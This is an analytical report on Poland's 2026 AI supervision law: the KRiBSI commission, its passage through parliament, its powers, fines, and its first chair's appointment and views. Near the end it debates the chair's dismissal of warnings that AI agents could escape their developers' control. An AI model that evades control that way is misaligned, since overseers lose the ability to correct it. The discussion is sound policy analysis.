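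The data protection authority did not get a seat on KRiBSI, even though many AI systems process personal data. The ministry expected the two bodies to cooperate. The authority sent its opinion on the bill on 23 April 2026, the same day that Lewiatan sent its own amendments to the speaker of the Sejm. A minority motion in the Sejm digital committee's report of 2 June, *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), would have given both the authority and the ombudsman places on a selection panel. The authority got a place on the panel that recommends KRiBSI's deputy chairs through an amendment from Lewica, Gawkowski's party, which the committee backed a week later. The amendment did not give the ombudsman a place.

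### The bill in parliament

The bill reached the Sejm on 9 April 2026. The digital committee worked on it in May, and members proposed 19 more amendments at the second reading on 10 June. The committee considered them the same day. It backed all six from Lewica and opposed all 13 from Konfederacja, a right-wing party that favours light regulation, according to the Sejm's *Dodatkowe sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026). The committee's chair, Bartłomiej Pejo, belonged to Konfederacja.

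Party loyalty seems to have affected at least one decision. The bill had given firms 14 days to report what they had done about a warning. Konfederacja and Lewica proposed almost identical clauses raising the limit to 21 days, and the committee chose Lewica's.

Other Konfederacja proposals would have changed more:

- **General-purpose models.** The party wanted to delete a clause applying the law to these models, or else limit it to what the AI Act requires. The concern was reasonable, given the European Commission's role. Article 1 of the published law does contain a limit of this kind.
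- **Data access.** Inspectors could have demanded data, including data in the cloud, only when it was absolutely necessary for assessing an AI system's risks. This would have gone some way towards meeting IAB Polska's objection.
- **The Social Council.** KRiBSI would have had to choose a pluralistic council that included scientists and non-governmental organisations, and to give brief reasons whenever it rejected the council's advice. This would have cost little and made the council harder to ignore.
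- **Fines.** The largest reduction for a firm that obeyed a warning only after being fined would have risen from 50% to 90%.

The committee had good reason to oppose the last of these. A firm could have ignored a warning, waited to see whether KRiBSI fined it, and then complied and paid only a tenth of the fine. It would also have had much less reason to report its own violations, since self-reporting earns at most the same 90% reduction in an ordinary settlement.

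Lewica's most useful amendment gave the Senate one month to vote on the Sejm's choice of chair, after which not voting would count as consent. With no deadline, the Senate could have left KRiBSI without a chair by not voting. Another Lewica amendment let the medicines and medical devices office approve the bodies that assess medical AI, so they would not need separate approval from the digital minister.

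The Sejm voted on the bill on 11 June and sent it to the Senate. On 25 June the Senate passed 25 amendments. One applied the one-month rule to the appointment of the first chair and required the chair to call KRiBSI's first meeting within a month of the Senate's consent. The government's bill had allowed three months after the law took effect, a deadline that could have passed before there was a chair.

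The Sejm accepted some of the Senate's amendments on 3 July, which completed the law's passage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The bill had grown from 122 articles to 127.

President Karol Nawrocki signed the Act on AI systems later that month. In January he had vetoed a bill applying the EU's Digital Services Act, objecting to officials deciding what people could publish online. He may have found the AI law easier to accept because KRiBSI supervises AI systems rather than people's posts and parliament chooses its chair, but this is a guess. The government published the law in Dziennik Ustaw on 27 July as *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), and most of it took effect on 11 August.

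### What the missed deadline meant

The AI Act's deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025, and the Polish law's main provisions took effect a year and nine days later. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji had budgeted for KRiBSI's first 20 employees to start work in the last quarter of 2025. After the deadline passed, the ministry told members of parliament that it was still working on the bill, which would make it possible to apply rules already in force.

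The most serious gap was in enforcing the bans on certain AI systems. The bans were already in force, and the rules on fines for breaking them had applied since August 2025, but Poland had no body that could investigate a violation under the AI Act or impose a fine. A person who suspected that a company was using a banned system had no AI supervisor to complain to. The delay also had a drawback for firms, which had nowhere to ask for a binding opinion.

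The delay did less damage than its length suggests. The European Commission was responsible for general-purpose models throughout, the data protection and consumer authorities kept their existing powers, and the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules before they took effect.

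## What the supervisory commission can do and how it began work

The rules on KRiBSI's membership and organisation took effect on 11 August 2026, and those on individual opinions, inspections, complaints and fines followed on 28 October. Between those dates, parliament chose the commission's first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, an official from the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

### The seven members

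KRiBSI's chair, two deputies and four regulators' representatives decide by a simple majority in an open vote. At least five of the seven must take part, and the chair settles ties.

Under the Act on AI systems, as printed in Dziennik Ustaw, parliament elects the chair for a five-year term, and nobody can serve more than two terms. Candidates need a master's degree, a substantial record in AI and at least three years of management experience at computing organisations. Parliament can dismiss a chair early only for a conviction for an intentional crime, a ban on holding public office, a breach of the rules on outside work and conflicts of interest, resignation, loss of Polish citizenship, or an incapacitating illness lasting more than three months.

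The chair appoints the deputies from up to three candidates, whom a panel of five selects in an open competition. One panel member has to come from the Social Council for AI, which KRiBSI has to choose first. KRiBSI therefore had to start work without deputies, with exactly the five members it needs for a vote. Until the chair appoints deputies, any of the four regulators can block every decision by not sending its representative.

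### How independent KRiBSI is

Article 19 makes all seven members independent in their work for KRiBSI, but the ministry houses and staffs the commission and pays its chair and deputies. The address KRiBSI gives, 27 Królewska Street in Warsaw, is the ministry's own. Inspectors who need technical help can get it from institutes that the minister supervises.

Some of these ties matter less than they appear to. The Act fixes the chair's pay as a multiple of a civil service base rate, so the minister cannot cut it after an unwelcome decision. The ministry's director general must cooperate with the chair on certain matters concerning KRiBSI's staff, who are formally independent when they act for KRiBSI. If the chair dies or is dismissed by parliament, the minister picks a temporary replacement, but only from the two deputies, whom the chair appointed. At the end of an ordinary term, the chair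 stays on until parliament elects a successor.

Funding is the more serious problem. The Act caps the resulting state spending at 9.3 million złoty in 2026 and 23.7 million in 2027, rising to 29.7 million in 2035. Even the last figure is below the ministry's earlier estimate of 31.1 million a year for KRiBSI and its office alone. Sharing the ministry's building and administration should close part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since most of the original estimate was for pay.

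On paper, Poland probably meets the AI Act's independence requirement, since Article 70 does not require a separate building or budget and Spain's agency also answers to a ministry. It is harder to judge whether KRiBSI has the adequate resources the article also requires. The chair must set out every year what KRiBSI needs to satisfy Article 70, and the minister must act if KRiBSI falls short. But the minister also monitors the spending cap, and the chair must cut spending if KRiBSI is about to exceed it. The Act has no rule for when these two duties conflict.

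The four regulators' representatives are a useful counterweight because they hold a majority and do not depend on the digital minister. But the Act gives them no fixed term, so their own institutions can presumably replace them at any time. They are also not paid for this work and have to fit it around their other jobs.

### What KRiBSI cannot supervise

The Act does not apply to national defence, the secret services, or scientific research and development. The research exemption ends when researchers test a system in real-world conditions. However, the civilian intelligence agencies must now describe their use of AI in a separate part of their annual reports.

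Article 3 extends the Polish Act to general-purpose AI models unless the Act states otherwise, but only as far as the EU's AI Act allows, so the European Commission still supervises the models' providers. KRiBSI can act against a Polish firm that builds a banned product on such a model, and the model's provider must cooperate with KRiBSI as necessary. This division is sensible because few national regulators could examine the most capable models, but it means that a Polish complaint about the model itself will end up with the European Commission.

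### Opinions, sandboxes and the Social Council

A firm that is unsure how the law applies to it can ask KRiBSI for an individual opinion. The firm pays 150 złoty, describes one issue and sets out its own view of the law. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If KRiBSI misses the deadline, the firm's own view becomes the opinion.

The silence rule protects firms from delays, but it is risky when the regulator is short of staff. A firm could propose a reading of the law that favours it and hope that KRiBSI does not answer in time. The Act limits this risk by allowing each applicant only one request every 30 days and excluding matters already before a court or an authority. KRiBSI can also correct or withdraw a wrong opinion, unless issuing it has had, or may have, irreversible effects. A firm that relied on the opinion in the meantime must not suffer for it. Publishing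 the opinions without names should help other firms with the same question. KRiBSI can also issue general explanations, which are probably a better use of its time when many firms ask the same thing.

The regulatory sandbox is for firms that want to test a system. KRiBSI chooses participants by competition, and they stay for six to twelve months. They receive either help with complying or temporary relief from certain requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation, event logs and the conformity assessment. The bans still apply. KRiBSI limits how many people the tests can affect, and participants have to inform those people. Large firms pay at most four times the minimum wage. A firm that completes the sandbox can request a free individual opinion, which KRiBSI must issue within 14 days. In this case, a missed deadline does not count as agreement. KRiBSI can also run sandboxes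 jointly with authorities in other countries, as Standerski had proposed in 2025.

The Social Council gives advice, names a member of the panel that selects the deputies, and can ask KRiBSI to open a case, which gives people a second route if KRiBSI does nothing about their complaint. The council is also the only body that can ask the Sejm to dismiss KRiBSI's chair over outside work or a conflict of interest. Its position is weakened because KRiBSI, under that chair, selects the council's members every two years and appoints the council's chair from candidates the members put forward.

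### A worked example: software that reads workers' emotions

Suppose a Polish company with 200 employees and a yearly turnover of €20 million runs a call centre. An update to its phone software adds a feature that scores each worker's voice for anger and stress, and managers start using the scores in performance reviews. A company could realistically break the law by accident this way. Rzeczpospolita's *Przed kontrolą KRiBSI. Jak uporządkować używanie AI w firmie* (2026) warned that AI functions can arrive in updates to programs a firm has used for years, and advised firms to start by finding out which ones they use.

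The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans selling systems for that purpose, so the software's supplier could also face a case. A tool that only analysed the wording of workers' emails would probably be legal, because the European Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

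Anyone, including workers and trade unions, can complain to KRiBSI online. They describe the system, the facts and why they think the company has broken the law. KRiBSI can then open a case or inspect the company first.

Inspections are normally remote and start at least seven days after the company receives notice (Siudem, 2026, *Kontrola KRiBSI w firmie będzie co do zasady zdalna*). A company could switch the feature off in that time, but inspectors can demand emails, documents and access to cloud systems, where traces of the scores may remain. If KRiBSI has good reason to suspect harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, it can send inspectors to the call centre without notice. A suspected breach of a ban that protects workers' privacy seems a plausible ground for this. Obstructing an inspection is itself punishable.

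The company then has 14 days to sign the inspection report or object to it. If the inspectors find violations, KRiBSI issues recommendations and normally allows at least 30 days to carry them out.

If the company ignores the recommendations, KRiBSI can open proceedings, which may last up to six months, not counting settlement talks. During that time it can warn the company to switch off the scoring and inform its staff. The company then has 21 days to report back. If it does nothing, KRiBSI can order it to inform the workers, alert other authorities and publish the fact that it ignored the warning. After a final decision, the company has 14 days to undo the effects, perhaps by deleting the scores and repeating the reviews.

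**The fine.** For a firm of this size, the maximum for a banned practice is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, which here is €1.4 million. For a large company it is the higher of the two, so a big employer using the same software would risk at least €35 million. The actual fine depends on matters such as how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected. If KRiBSI settled on €100,000, the company's own conduct could still change the amount:

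| What the company does | Possible reduction | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reports itself before the case, then settles | 30% to 90% | €10,000 to €70,000 |
| Settles after a complaint | 20% to 70% | €30,000 to €80,000 |
| Obeys the warning within three months of being fined | 10% to 50% | €50,000 to €90,000 |
| None of these | None | €100,000 |

To settle, the company must stop the violation, disclose everything relevant and give up its right to appeal. Otherwise it has a month to appeal to the competition and consumer court in Warsaw. An appeal costs 1,000 złoty, and the company does not have to pay the fine while the appeal is pending.

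The worker gets little from these proceedings. Only the company is a party to the case, so the worker cannot appeal if KRiBSI drops it. Any fine goes to the state budget. A settlement can include a promise to repair the harm, but a worker who wants compensation will usually have to go to court.

KRiBSI has a faster procedure for systems that directly endanger life, health, safety or fundamental rights. It investigates for no more than seven days and can order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it, with immediate effect.

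### Choosing the first chair

According to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026), the Sejm amended its rules on 4 September 2026 so that its speaker or any 35 deputies could nominate the commission's chair. Six days later, 22 civil society organisations asked the speakers of both houses to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026) argued that openness would improve the chances of finding someone independent and well qualified.

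The organisations got their hearing, but there was only one candidate. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* on 11 September that Krzypkowska, then deputy director of the ministry's GovTech department, was the only one so far, and nobody else had joined her by the hearing on 15 September.

Krzypkowska studied at the mathematics and information science faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology and also has a degree in philosophy. She worked at Microsoft before joining the ministry, where she directed the research and innovation department. There she was responsible for the Polish language model PLLuM and setting up two AI computing centres, known as "AI factories", in Poznań and Kraków. She also co-wrote the government's AI policy and oversaw its implementation, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026).

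This is a strong technical record, and few people in Poland have probably had more practice in applying AI policy, but she would also be supervising her former colleagues. At the hearing, representatives of civil society organisations asked her about KRiBSI's independence, and on the day of the Senate vote she said that she would be independent of the ministry, as Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026) reported. A complaint about a public service built on PLLuM would be a good test of that independence, and she would do well to leave that case to others. A less dramatic but more frequent test will be KRiBSI's comments on the draft AI laws and policies that ministers have to send it, many of which will come from her old ministry.

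The Sejm elected her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. The Senate consented on 24 September, more than two weeks before the legal deadline for the appointment.

### The first months of work

At the hearing, Krzypkowska presented KRiBSI as a regulator that mainly helps firms use AI safely and only secondarily punishes them. She argued that uncertainty about how officials will apply a rule can trouble businesses more than the rule itself. She therefore wanted to begin with general explanations, education and sandboxes. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), she wanted the sandboxes to offer legal advice as well as the safe technical environments and expert help that small and medium-sized firms often lack.

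Her inspection plans were more specific. The first plan would cover systems that assess emotions at work, "undressing" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and tools that generate images of child sexual abuse. New EU bans on the last two were due to take effect on 2 December 2026. She later added the labelling of deepfakes to the plan. These are good choices for a small regulator, since the bans are fairly clear and the victims are easy to identify. But many makers of undressing apps are probably outside Poland, and KRiBSI will need help from other authorities to reach them.

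Complaints started arriving before KRiBSI could act on them. The headline of an interview with Krzypkowska on 30 September mentioned the first ones, four weeks before the rules on complaints took effect. From 28 October KRiBSI could inspect and fine companies and public bodies, as Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026) reported. Experts interviewed for Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś rusza nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) thought many firms were not ready, mainly because they knew too little about the rules.

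By 2 November KRiBSI had held its first meeting, ahead of the legal deadline of 11 November. It had also opened online services, with sections for complaints and individual opinions on its website, and started recruiting the Social Council, as Krzypkowska had promised. Besides giving advice, the council is needed to complete the panel that selects the deputies.

As of early December, there was no public sign that KRiBSI had fined anyone. This is unsurprising, because the commission had held its enforcement powers for less than six weeks and a single case can take six months.

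### Krzypkowska on the risks of AI

In Rzeczpospolita's 30 September interview, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), Norbert Nowotnik asked Krzypkowska whether people should fear autonomous AI agents, given recent warnings from AI's creators. She replied that talk of agents taking control was plain anthropomorphism. She argued that people write today's agents, and that even if a system is a "black box" or can improve itself, somebody designed and trained it. She asked why responsibility should fall on the product rather than its maker.

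She also questioned the motives behind the warnings, since fear attracts attention and a developer makes its model sound impressive by announcing that it is so good it has to be stopped. She did not accuse everyone who gives such warnings of exploiting fear, and she accepted that AI carries risks. She advised looking at who is speaking, in what context, and what they do.

She put present harms first mainly because she thought the debate about hypothetical future systems distracts from them. She noted that AI can already decide whether someone gets a job, even though some people describe today's AI as the technology's Stone Age. She also worried that an algorithm's owner could change what people read while they believe it is objective, and that a system could adapt its arguments to a user's personality, for example by frightening an anxious person.

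Krzypkowska is right about responsibility, and the AI Act likewise places duties on the companies that make and use AI. But assigning responsibility does not settle whether people can lose control of an AI system. A computer virus can spread far beyond what its author intended, even though it has no mind. Programmers also write only part of an agent, the code around the model. The model learns much of its behaviour in training, and its developers cannot fully predict that behaviour.

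The argument about motives is weaker still. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and the limits on AI that researchers called for in September 2026 could have cost their employers money.

Her priorities are easier to defend than her reasons for them. KRiBSI has no authority over the providers of the most capable models, but it can act against an employer who scores workers' emotions. Her scepticism could matter more in KRiBSI's public information work. She told a Sejm committee that she wanted KRiBSI to respond quickly to AI incidents by explaining what was true and what was exaggerated, giving the example of online posts announcing the end of the world or of the internet. Such explanations would be useful as long as KRiBSI checks each claim on its merits, including claims about agents that escape their developers' control.

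The Act will require the chair to send the Sejm a report by 31 March each year, starting in 2027. The report must analyse where AI systems and general-purpose models are heading in Poland, what risks they may bring and which groups are most exposed.
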